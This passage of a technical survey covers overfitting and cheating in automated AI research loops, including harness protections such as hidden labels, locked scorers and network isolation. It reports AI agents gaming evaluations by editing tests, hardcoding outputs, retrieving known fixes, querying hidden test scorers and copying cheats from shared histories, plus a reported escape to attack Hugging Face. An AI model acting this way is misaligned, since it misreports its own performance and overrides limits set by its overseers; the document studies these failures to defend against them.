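Bertran and colleagues found that Claude Opus agents did as well or slightly better on held-out data with the one-bit ladder than with ordinary scores, even though one bit per experiment doesn't distinguish a large gain from a tiny one. This held on all eight datasets they tested, which covered tables, text, images, a generative model, a language model and a model of human preferences. They ran each search three times with each kind of feedback. On the five classification tasks, the ladder's validation scores differed from the held-out scores by at most 1.9 points, well within the margins.

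Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between strategies whose effects are large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer. If so, the result may not extend to searches that have already found the large effects and are now finding small ones.

They also measured how much the winning strategies depended on the validation set. Each time a search with ordinary scores set a new record, another agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, about a sentence or two. A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data or anything else from the search. A summary that short can describe a good recipe but has no room for the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

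The fresh agents matched the original on 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on the image classification tasks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Doubling the summary to 64 tokens gave the same count. With a blank summary, agents only reached the level of a search's first attempt, so the summaries contained what the search had found. On the language modelling task, performance stayed the same with summaries as short as 16 tokens, which was enough for the network's size, the optimiser, the activation function, the batch size and a normalisation setting. At 8 tokens, the summary left out some of these settings and performance dropped sharply.

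The test for a match was loose, since a rebuilt model passed if its validation score was no more than 5% worse than the original's. A model with 94% accuracy could lose 4.7 points and still pass. On a score near 1 bit per byte, 5% is 0.05, which is more than the total gain of 0.028 in Karpathy's overnight run. The experiment is good evidence against gross overfitting, but it couldn't have detected overfitting the size of a typical late improvement in autoresearch. Comparing validation scores directly with held-out scores is more sensitive, and Bertran and colleagues found that those two curves also stayed close together.

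Agents told to maximise validation performance at all costs produced very different results. For 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. None of those 38 could be rebuilt to within 5% of the original from a 128-token summary, whereas 58 of the other 64 could.

However, besides changing the instruction, the experiment let the agents open the validation examples and labels, and on some tasks the validation set was much smaller or contained deliberate labelling errors. The agents overfitted by training on the validation data, which the original setup had made impossible. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an aggressive prompt does when the harness keeps the examples hidden.

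### Certifying the winner after the search

A builder who wants the loop to receive full scores can leave the search unchanged and check its result on a held-out test set. If that set has 5,000 examples and is used only once, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the seventh improvement on the ladder. The drawback is that those examples can't be used for training or validation.

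Ning and colleagues used this approach in their study of 36 molecular prediction tasks. Their agents could change one of three things in each search: the description of the molecules, the model code, or the training data, to which they could add outside measurements. After each search, the harness froze the configuration with the best average validation gain, retrained it and scored it once on held-out molecules. The gains below are relative to a strong baseline:

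| Benchmark | Agents changed | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 tasks) | Molecule description | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| | Model code | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| | Training data | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | Molecule description | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| | Model code | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| | Training data | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Polaris (4 tasks) | Molecule description | 0.028 | −0.014 |
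| | Model code | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| | Training data | 0.022 | −0.019 |

The nine validation gains add up to 0.241 and the nine held-out gains to 0.060, so about a quarter of the apparent progress carried over to held-out data. It would have been hard to predict from the validation gains which ones would carry over. On TDC, the gain from model code was the largest on validation but almost disappeared on held-out data, while the gain from training data fell from 0.032 to 0.013. On MoleculeNet, the gain from model code was slightly larger on held-out data than on validation.

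Ning and colleagues explain the two most striking failures differently. They attribute the fall from 0.041 to 0.003 to selection among a hundred trials on small validation sets. The gap between the validation and held-out scores was present from the first configuration the search kept, and it widened as the validation score rose. Their comparison can't separate plain selection bias from adaptation to the examples, because both raise the validation score without raising the held-out score as much.

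They attribute the fall from 0.022 to −0.019 to the outside data, which came from laboratory tests that didn't match the held-out molecules. A filter had already removed the test molecules from that data. The ladder wouldn't have prevented this failure, because its bound assumes that the validation examples come from the same population as the data that matter later. Polaris has only four tasks, though, so chance could also explain part of the reversal.

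Ning and colleagues used validation scores to choose the type of change for each task, then reported the held-out results, which were 0.013 for TDC, 0.011 for MoleculeNet and 0.042 for Polaris. In the table, training-data changes did best on the held-out data for TDC, but choosing them for that reason would turn the held-out set into a validation set, and the TDC figure would no longer be a clean estimate.

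Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, turned the same idea into a protocol for empirical research. The agent follows written instructions and can edit a single script but not the scorer. The harness logs every attempt, including discarded ones and crashes, and saves the code for each so that others can recompute any row of the log. After the search, the researcher scores the final script once on held-out data from 2017 to 2025.

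On that data, the first two winning methods beat the simple average and the third lost to it, whether or not the four pandemic quarters of 2020 are included. Without those quarters, the first two won by 14% and 26%, and the third lost by 16.5%. With them, the first two also beat the best methods from the original study, which were only 2.6% better than the average.

The log helps to interpret the failure. Shin's instructions forbade combinations with other methods and encouraged the agent to combine near-misses if progress stalled. All three searches drifted from the assignment, but the one whose result didn't hold up had stayed closest to it, so drift alone doesn't explain the failure.

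Shin calls the later data "a guardrail rather than proof". The language model's training data may have included information about the economy of 2017 to 2025, which could influence the code the model writes even if the workspace contains no later data.

A held-out set can also improve the choice of winner, if the builder has enough labelled data for three sets. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes a research agent from Meta that competes in past Kaggle competitions. Its harness gives the agents 80% of the labelled data for training, uses another 10% to score candidates during the search, and uses the last 10% to choose among them at the end. It hides the labels of both 10% sets from the agents. The competition's own test set then provides a final result free of selection bias.

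Earlier work on such agents found that choosing the final candidate by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points, which researchers took as a sign of overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that the cause was noisy evaluation, not memorised data. In earlier systems, agents reported their own scores, which bugs could inflate, and different candidates could be scored on different random splits. With fixed splits and external scoring, the Meta agent kept improving, beating 81.5% of competition entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72.

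*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar gap and suggests that it may grow with the number of different validation methods among the candidates rather than the number of submissions. The paper doesn't test this explanation. It did test adding strict validation rules to the agents' prompt, but the experiment was too small to show whether they helped.

Telling agents about a final check on held-out data may change what they do. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to detect and segment verses in recordings of Quran recitation. Some of the programs contained memorised answers, but this stopped when one added paragraph disclosed that there was a held-out set. The programs still differed in how well they handled rare events. The held-out check also confirmed that the best program made about a tenth as many errors as the hand-built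 system it later replaced.

### When the agent can query the test set

Hiding a test set's labels doesn't keep it held out if an agent can repeatedly query its score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 800 research runs, including one in which an agent had to classify records in three network-security datasets. The agent trained reasonable classifiers, then wrote a script that tried different decision thresholds, sent the results to the scoring service for the hidden test set, and kept the threshold with the highest accuracy. The log records 128 calls to the service. One of the final thresholds was 0.99992, an extreme value the agent had not checked on any data of its own.

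The agent never saw a label, and three thresholds are too few to fit many individual examples. But tuning them to the scorer can still fit them to systematic features of the test set that the training data doesn't show, such as an unusual share of attacks. Fei and colleagues conclude that this tuning produced much of the reported lead over the best published result, although the automated check had marked the run as valid.

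The harness could have prevented this by giving the agent a separate validation score and allowing only one call to the test scorer, after the agent submitted its final program. Adding a second score to the loop wouldn't be enough because, as Fei and colleagues point out, any score the agent can see becomes another target.

The ladder's calculation can also be used when a builder needs the same held-out set for several searches. If ten successive searches each submit one winner and the harness returns only pass or fail, the tenth winner can depend on nine earlier results, which have 512 possible combinations. With 5,000 examples and a total failure probability of 5%, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a single use. The calculation no longer applies if people read the exact scores and discuss them before starting the next search.

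### Why many reused benchmarks hold up

Public benchmarks still work, although in theory they should have stopped working long ago because thousands of researchers have tuned their models to the same test sets. Mania and colleagues summarise studies that built new test sets for three standard image benchmarks, ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy generally fell on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. The MNIST study found no overfitting. Bertran and colleagues cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

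Mania and colleagues attribute part of this to the similarity of the models. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, they are also lucky on mostly the same examples, so the second adds little risk of overfitting. The worst-case theory ignores this similarity and counts every new model as another chance to score well by luck. On ImageNet, models agreed much more often than their accuracy alone would imply. Given this agreement, the same test set can support about four times as many models at the same level of confidence. Bertran and colleagues' explanation, that good strategies are short, is compatible with this one.

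These findings don't contradict the failures, because the circumstances differed, most obviously in the size of the validation set. Bertran and colleagues' ordinary searches used at least 5,000 validation examples. Shin's agents made 201 to 232 attempts per search at 65 forecast dates, and Hu and Tang's scores were inflated most when the loop had only 16 questions.

The risk of overfitting also depends on how directly the agent can act on the validation data. In autoresearch, a change to the recipe affects the score only through a new training run on other text, which makes it hard to fit particular validation examples. By contrast, a decision threshold acts directly on the test predictions, and an agent that can open the validation file can train on it. Bertran and colleagues' agents went from almost no overfitting to severe overfitting when they gained that access, although other conditions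 changed too.

Overfitting the validation set matters more for small gains than for large ones. If a new architecture raises accuracy by 10 points, a bias of 1 point doesn't change the decision. Ning and colleagues started from a strong baseline, where most of the validation gains were under 5%, so a bias of similar size could entirely explain some of them. The reassuring studies of public benchmarks mostly concern the ranking of models, not the exact size of each gain, so they provide little evidence that an improvement of half a point is real.

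A new test set built by repeating the original procedure can reveal only adaptation to the old examples. Shin's later data and the Polaris molecules also differed in kind from the search data, so failures on them may come from a changed economy or a different laboratory test. Limiting feedback can't fix failures with those causes.

For most searches, the sensible default is to keep the validation examples out of the agent's workspace, return full scores, and score the frozen winner once on held-out data that resembles its intended use. The one-bit ladder makes more sense when there is too little data for a separate test set, or when the builder needs a guarantee for the winner's validation score. Trying it carries little risk, since Bertran and colleagues' agents performed no worse with it, but with a few hundred validation examples its margin is too wide to certify a small gain. At 500 examples,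 the margin for the seventh improvement would be 15 points.

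## Keeping test answers and scoring code out of the candidates' reach

The one-bit ladder and the final held-out test both assume that an agent learns about the hidden examples only from its scores, and that the original scoring code produces those scores. If an agent can open the answer file or edit the scoring code, neither method protects anything, however large the validation set is.

A false score can arise in three ways:

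- Leakage: the candidate gets information about the test answers that it shouldn't have. It may have trained on the test labels, or the agent may have looked up a published solution.
- Tampering: the agent or the candidate changes the code or data that produces the score.
- Gaming: the candidate satisfies an unaltered scorer without doing the task. A program might contain the outputs that the tests expect instead of computing them.

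A benchmark needs both hidden answers, so that candidates can't read them, and a locked scorer, so that the agent can't edit it. Even with both, a wrong program can pass if the tests are too weak.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, points out in *AI models can cheat on evaluations* (2025) that the agent's motive doesn't matter. If a model reached its score by a route the evaluator didn't mean to allow, the measurement is invalid, even if the model broke no written rule. A builder can therefore throw out the score without first deciding whether the agent meant to cheat.

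### What each lock stops

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested protection against leakage and protection against tampering separately on three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, classifying small images, and classifying sentences as positive or negative. Each run starts in a fresh workspace that contains the training script, the scoring script and the data, including the test files. The agent proposes edits, and the harness applies them, runs training and scoring, and logs which files the training script opens.

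The study compared four levels of protection. In the open setting, the agent can edit the scorer, and the training script can read the test files. With the scorer locked, the harness ignores any edits to the scoring script and computes the score with a clean copy from outside the workspace. With the test data blocked, the training script can't open the test files, but the agent can still edit the scorer. The last setting applies both protections.

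A scripted attacker tried both tampering and leakage in every run, with 120 runs per setting for each of two language models. The results were the same for both models:

| Protection | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

With only one safeguard in place, the attacker still got a false score in every run. The results in this table were predictable from the design, but they are useful because builders often add one safeguard and treat the problem as solved.

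Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control agent that changed nothing, and their detectors raised no false alarms. But in the open setting, the reported score differed from the reference score in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They labelled these runs inconclusive. A mismatch is a reason to look at the log, but it doesn't prove tampering.

Two ordinary agents, prompted only to improve the metric, tried to change the scoring in half of their runs and never tried to open the test files during training. Locking the scorer reduced the success rate of these attempts to zero.

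That last result should be read with caution because the language models tested, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, are far weaker than the models that run research loops in 2026. The scripted results describe the locks and hardly depend on the model, but the behaviour of the ordinary agents does. A small model may edit a scoring script out of confusion, and it may leave the test files alone because it did not generate the idea of using them. The attempt rate was also 0.5 for both models. One of the two agents may have edited the scorer every time and the other never, in which case the rate would be weak evidence of how agents in general behave.

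The slowdown depended on what the agent did. For the control agent, both locks together added about 2% to the median run time. For the ordinary agents, blocking the test data added only a few percent, but locking the scorer added 25 to 31%, because these agents triggered more rounds of scoring and each round needed a trusted computation. That slowdown would reduce a loop from 100 experiments a night to between 76 and 80. The loss should be smaller when training takes much longer than scoring.

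### How often agents cheat

CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. A language model flagged suspicious cases, and people confirmed each success. Hamin and Edelman (2025) summarise the results for three benchmarks. Cybench and CVE-Bench test hacking skills, and SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. CAISI divides cheating into two categories. Solution contamination occurs when answers leak to the model during an evaluation, rather than through its training data. Grader gaming occurs when the model exploits the automatic scoring.

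| Benchmark | What agents did | Type | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code, with the bug already fixed | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or added special cases for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

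The shares count only successful cheating, and they are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. The absolute numbers are small. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models were each tested on 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated successfully twice by reading newer code, and o4-mini did so five times by overfitting to the tests. CVE-Bench stands out because several of its tasks had a loophole that more than one model found.

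Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the test files to change the expected results or skip failing tests. This never worked, because the harness restores the original test files before grading. Restoring them adds almost no overhead and doesn't require judging what the agent was trying to do.

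Cheating that succeeds 0.3% of the time barely affects a benchmark average, but a search loop reports its best candidate, and the keep-if-better rule will select one that gets an excellent score by cheating. If each candidate has a 0.3% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is 26% in a night of 100 experiments and 88% in a run of 700, like Karpathy's.

The 2025 rates are also out of date. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models, reran two benchmarks under stricter isolation in June 2026. Naman Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an auditing model first reviewed 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without being given the pass/fail results. Of the successful fixes, 63% came from retrieving the known solution. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's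 stored history in 9%.

Cursor then removed the project history before each run, restoring it only for scoring, and blocked the network except for approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's fell by less than a point.

If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the problems whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have fallen to about 32%. So it could evidently solve most of them unaided, and the share of retrieved answers greatly overstates the inflation of the score. The inflation was still large enough to change the order of models on the second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual:

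| Model | Usual harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

Composer 2.5 beats GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the first column and loses to both in the second.

Cursor made these measurements itself, and it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks leak because it maintains a private one, although the largest drop it published on SWE-bench Pro was for its own model. Its copies of the tasks predated a fix by the SWE-bench team that removes future history. Blocking the network also prevents legitimate uses such as reading documentation, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Jain notes that cheating attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, as autoresearch's instructions do.

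Scientific code gives agents other openings. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked coding agents to improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks. In a pilot study, they gave an agent each paper with its original code and data and let it report its own result. On 5 of 12 tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation severely in at least one of four ways:

- reporting results for a favourable part of the test set only
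- using test data to choose models or settings
- changing the metric or the evaluation script
- writing fixed outputs into the program, or copying them from earlier runs

Many of the original repositories lacked a fixed data split, a clear definition of the metric or a complete evaluation script. An agent working in such a repository has to make choices that the benchmark should have fixed, and some choices give higher scores than others.

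For the main study, Zhong and colleagues rebuilt each task with fixed splits and a verified baseline. The research agent saw only training and validation data, a second agent scored its work on the hidden test set, and a third, the auditor, searched the record for misconduct. Four research agents worked on 25 tasks, and the auditor flagged no run. Auditors from three model families re-examined half of the runs and agreed. These auditors also caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. That makes the clean result more convincing, but it doesn't rule out kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet. The study also doesn't show which change mattered most, because the rebuilt tasks, the hidden test set and the auditor were all introduced at once.

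An agent can know exactly how the scorer works without causing leakage, as long as it can't see or change what the scorer uses. In the largest gain in the main study, Claude Opus reduced the error on a power-grid task by 64.4%, partly by adding a version of the evaluation metric to the training objective. It knew the formula for the score but had no access to the test answers, and the gain held up on hidden data.

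### Data from outside

An agent that can download training data may bring in the test set without noticing. Many public datasets compile the same original measurements, so a new file can contain the test examples under another name. In the molecular study by Ning and colleagues, the harness put every outside file through a filter with three layers:

1. It reduces each molecule to a standard form, ignoring differences such as salts and electric charge, and removes any that match a training, validation or test molecule.
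2. If more than 5% of a task's test molecules appear in the file, it rejects the whole file.
3. It removes molecules that are nearly identical to a test molecule, which it defines as a structural similarity of at least 0.9.

The filter rejected three proposed sources. A database of drug measurements in humans contained 88% of the test molecules for one task and 89% for another, and a collection on mutations contained 64% for a third. Overlap this large suggests that the file and the benchmark come from the same original data. Deleting only the matching rows would be risky, because any test molecule the matching missed would stay in the file with its answer.

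Strict filtering still left the agents with useful data. Eighteen sources passed, contributing 1,666 training rows after filtering. One rejection concerned the drug half-life task, where independent sources later improved the held-out score by about 8% over the baseline.

A source that passes the filter may not help. Outside data lowered the held-out score in the Polaris searches, which admitted much more of it than the TDC searches did. A builder needs the filter to rule out false gains and the held-out test to check whether the data helps.

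The filter requires the list of test molecules, so it should run on the scorer's side. If the agent ran it, the list would be in the agent's workspace. The agent probably shouldn't receive detailed match counts either, because it could submit small files and use the counts to find out which molecules are in the test set.

### Building the protection

*MELD* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a harness for teams of research agents on 22 machine-learning tasks. It covers the first four protections below. The protections are listed in the order a builder should add them, with prevention before detection.

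1. Keep the test labels private. MELD stores them outside the agents' workspace. For a task on house prices, agents get 1,022 labelled rows for training, another 146 form the validation set, and the labels of the remaining 292 stay in a private directory. For language modelling, the file path of the validation text is blank inside the agents' environment, and only the outside scorer can read the real file. Copies matter as much as the original: CAISI once found that agents had discovered an answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

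2. Run the scorer in a separate process. The agent hands over a model, a program or a set of predictions, and the scorer computes the number itself, so a score that the agent reports never counts. If the scorer has to run the candidate's code, that code needs its own process without the labels. MELD's game tasks have a further complication, because the scorer plays each strategy against an opponent that makes random choices. The harness isolates the opponent's random numbers from the candidate, which could otherwise predict or disturb them.

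3. Restore the scoring files before every run. MELD does this before each validation and builds a clean directory each time it scores a game strategy. Ning and colleagues go further and restore every file outside the agent's assignment, so an agent working on the description of molecules can't change the model code. Restoration is a second line of defence when someone has set a file permission wrongly, and it also removes anything that an earlier candidate left behind.

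4. Restrict the network. MELD turns it off for image and language candidates. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), CAISI says that it is moving its coding evaluations fully offline, while its hacking evaluations will allow package installation and a list of approved websites. Installing the packages in advance usually removes the main legitimate reason for access.

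5. Log what agents open and run, and read the logs. The logger in Atinafu and Cohen's harness runs inside the training process, so it can miss files that the candidate opens through another program. They recommend logging at the level of the operating system instead. Someone also has to look at the results. CAISI found that language models detected cheating more reliably when they knew the intended solution, and that combining several reviewers reduced the effect of any one reviewer's mistakes.

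A network restriction works only if the model cannot escape the isolation around it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), they were apparently trying to cheat on tests OpenAI had given them. Most research loops use weaker models on tasks that offer less incentive to cheat, but the incident is a good reason to include the fifth layer even when the first four look complete.

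These protections do little against gaming, which requires neither tampering with the scorer nor knowing the secret answers. CAISI suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as tests with different input values from the visible ones. A program that merely stores the expected outputs will fail these tests. Reading the winning program is still necessary to catch cases that no test anticipates, such as the majority votes in Lange and colleagues' mathematics task.

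Private labels also don't prevent overfitting through repeated legitimate queries. MELD's results table gives the best held-out score among all the candidates in a run, so some selection bias probably remains. Isolating the scorer doesn't make a test meaningful either. On MELD's Titanic survival task, the starting program scored 94.3% when Tang and colleagues measured it again, compared with 83.0% for their human reference solution. A starting program shouldn't beat a strong human solution by 11 points, so something is probably odd about the test or the reference.

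Autoresearch has none of the five layers, only an instruction to the agent not to change `prepare.py`. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, points out that the agent could also remove the time limit. Making `prepare.py` read-only would help but wouldn't be enough, because the agent's own file, `train.py`, enforces the time limit, calls the evaluation function and prints the score.

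A safer version would have `train.py` only train and save the model. An outside process would stop the training after five minutes, load the model and score it on text kept outside the workspace. Because the agent also writes the model's code, the scorer would have to check that the model predicts each token using only earlier tokens.

According to the notes, the instruction is sufficient, at least for this project and for Claude. That may well be right for one person who experiments overnight and reads the winning changes in the morning, but the instruction looks weak as a general defence. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated on 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer probably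 intended. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but their compliance also depends on what other agents have done.

### When agents share a history

Many loops show each agent earlier agents' attempts and scores so that it can build on them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when that history contains a cheat, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

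Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and forbade them to write code for particular test inputs. An agent cheated if its program used such code to pass the faulty test.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any shared history to copy from. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who weren't given it.

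After that, it depended on what the history contained. The rows below come from three separate experiments with the same model:

| What the agent saw in the shared history | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

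The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw its verdicts cheated. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating.

With one accepted cheat in the history, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. That result may not extend to other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

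Cheating also spread without any acceptance labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

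Every task in these experiments had a test that honest work couldn't pass, so the incentive to cheat was unusually strong. Cheating may be much less common in most research loops, where honest improvement is possible. But honest improvement gets harder as a search runs out of good ideas, while the goal is still a better score.

A keep-if-better loop resembles the worst row of the table. It logs each winner as kept, and the next agent starts from that winner's code. A loop like AlphaEvolve, which favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to vary, will tend to pass on a successful cheat more often than honest work. The instructions may also include a sentence much like the one Vaid identified, stating that the system keeps any change that improves the score.

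Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. In a research loop, a candidate that beats the record would not be accepted until it had also passed a second, private check. Because the loop queries that check repeatedly, the limits on reusing held-out data apply to it as well. The delay matters because warnings work much better before acceptance. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the system had already labeled it as accepted.

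A rejected cheat probably shouldn't stay in the history that agents read. People need the full log, including the code of every cheat, but it can be kept outside the workspace. This is a reasonable precaution, but there is no direct evidence for it because Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

If a cheat turns up late, the builder has to discard the candidates that descend from it and go back to the last clean one. Starting the agents afresh is also worthwhile. When agents were given a new problem with an empty history, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had also started with an empty history. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

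## Detecting when the scorer has changed between two scores

Locking the scoring files keeps agents from changing them, but a maintainer's bug fix, a package update or a move to another machine can still change the scores. Scorer drift is an unrecorded or unapproved change in the scorer, its data or its environment between two scores being compared. It is easy to miss because the new score usually looks as plausible as the old one.

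### What can change

Sometimes the scoring code has changed. τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, lets users rescore saved conversations with newer grading code. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) rescored four files of telecom conversations this way. The new code misread how the agent had run, and it rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished normally.

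The data can change too. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reran 1,929 stored evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself and selects among its versions by test results. The pass-or-fail verdict changed in 23 of them. Seven of the 23 came from one task, whose list of required tests had lost an entry since the original run.

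Nine more came from the environment, because the tests needed a web page that the isolated rerun couldn't reach. (The last seven had no known cause and didn't recur on a second machine.) Environments can decay quickly. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to packages, public interfaces or websites had broken 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, after its release. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap between scores on the same benchmark under the most and least generous resource limits. Rounding differences between machines are another environmental cause, though their effects are usually smaller.

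Finally, a setting's actual value can differ from its declared value. HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, lists accuracy on airline customer-service tasks as if it had graded every attempt. Liu found that the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped without triggering that ending. HAL graded 51% of this agent's attempts and stored the rest as failures. It graded 98% of attempts by an agent built for the benchmark. Grading the missing attempts raised the general-purpose agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap between the two agents. Although this error was there from the start, it spoils a comparison in the same way as a scorer that changes over time.

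### What drift looks like in a plot

The most useful plot shows the scores of the search's candidates next to those of a reference submission, a stored candidate that the harness rescores at intervals.

| Cause | Reference submission | Search candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Scatters around a constant level | Scatter around the search's own trend |
| Sudden drift | Moves to a new level and stays there | Most shift at the same moment, not always by the same amount |
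| Gradual drift | Slopes, or scatters more and more widely | The same, but hard to tell from real progress |
| Tampering by one candidate | Stays the same | One jumps, and its descendants keep the gain |
| Wrong actual setting from the start | Stays the same | One type always scores too high or too low |

Unlike drift, which usually comes from ordinary maintenance, tampering is deliberate. If a candidate alters the shared scorer, the plot looks the same as it would after sudden drift, and only the log of file changes can show who made the change.

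Noise can look like drift when there are few scores to compare. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), an unchanged research agent passed between 105 and 123 of 149 checks in repeated runs, including 116 and 109 in two consecutive runs. Someone who had updated a library between those two runs would probably have attributed the drop to the update.

### How a wrong setting reversed a result at Meta

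A reference submission can't reveal an error that was there from the start, because its score never changes. *Verify, Don't Trust* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error from work at Meta to improve the first stage of a video recommender, which picks a few thousand videos out of hundreds of millions for final ranking. This stage first finds P candidates with a fast search. An optional component, the interaction head, can then score those candidates more carefully, and the system returns the best K.

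An early automated research loop compared the system without the head (the control) and with it (the treatment). Both runs declared P = 3,000 and K = 600, but the control returned 3,000 videos and the treatment returned 600. The treatment scored 22 percentage points lower, and the loop mistakenly attributed the difference to the head.

The score was the hit rate, the share of videos people had clicked that appeared in the returned list. A longer list can only raise it, since adding videos never removes a hit, and a list of every video on the platform would score 100%. Here is an invented example with 100 clicked videos:

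| | Hits in the first 600 | Hits in all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the head | 43 | 70 |
| With the head | 48 | 70 |

The head moves five more clicked videos into the top 600, so it is better. But if the control returns all 3,000 videos and the treatment returns only 600, the scores are 70% and 48%, and the head seems to lower the score by 22 points.

The comparison was even more lopsided. Both runs started from 3,000 candidates. If these were the same videos, the treatment's list was a subset of the control's, so a perfect head could at best have tied the control.

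Fu and colleagues then introduced EvoPilot, a system in which agents plan and run experiments but a person approves each round and reviews each comparison. The reviewer rejected the result, which led the team to find the mismatch. To confirm it, they set the declared K to 1. The control's hit rate should have dropped sharply, but it moved by only about half a point, so the setting had almost no effect. After the repair, the same test gave a hit rate near zero. Trying an extreme value is an easy way to check any setting.

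The first comparison after the repair showed a gain of 4.8 points, but the underlying model had also changed. A cleaner comparison used the same trained model and returned 3,000 videos in both runs, with the head choosing from 6,000 candidates. The head gained 3.20 points. Publishing an identical model twice had changed the score by 0.36 points, so the gain is about nine times the only available measure of noise. One pair of publications is weak evidence for how large the noise is, but the estimate would have to be far too low for noise to explain the gain.

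A separate randomised test on real users found a relative gain of 0.66% in the share of eligible sessions with a certain kind of engagement. If that share had been 20%, it would have risen to about 20.13%. This gain can't be converted into the offline gain or vice versa, because the offline gain is in percentage points and concerns clicked videos rather than sessions. The online test is good evidence that the head works, but it isn't evidence about EvoPilot, since the head would have performed the same whoever had chosen it.

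### When two valid runs make an invalid comparison

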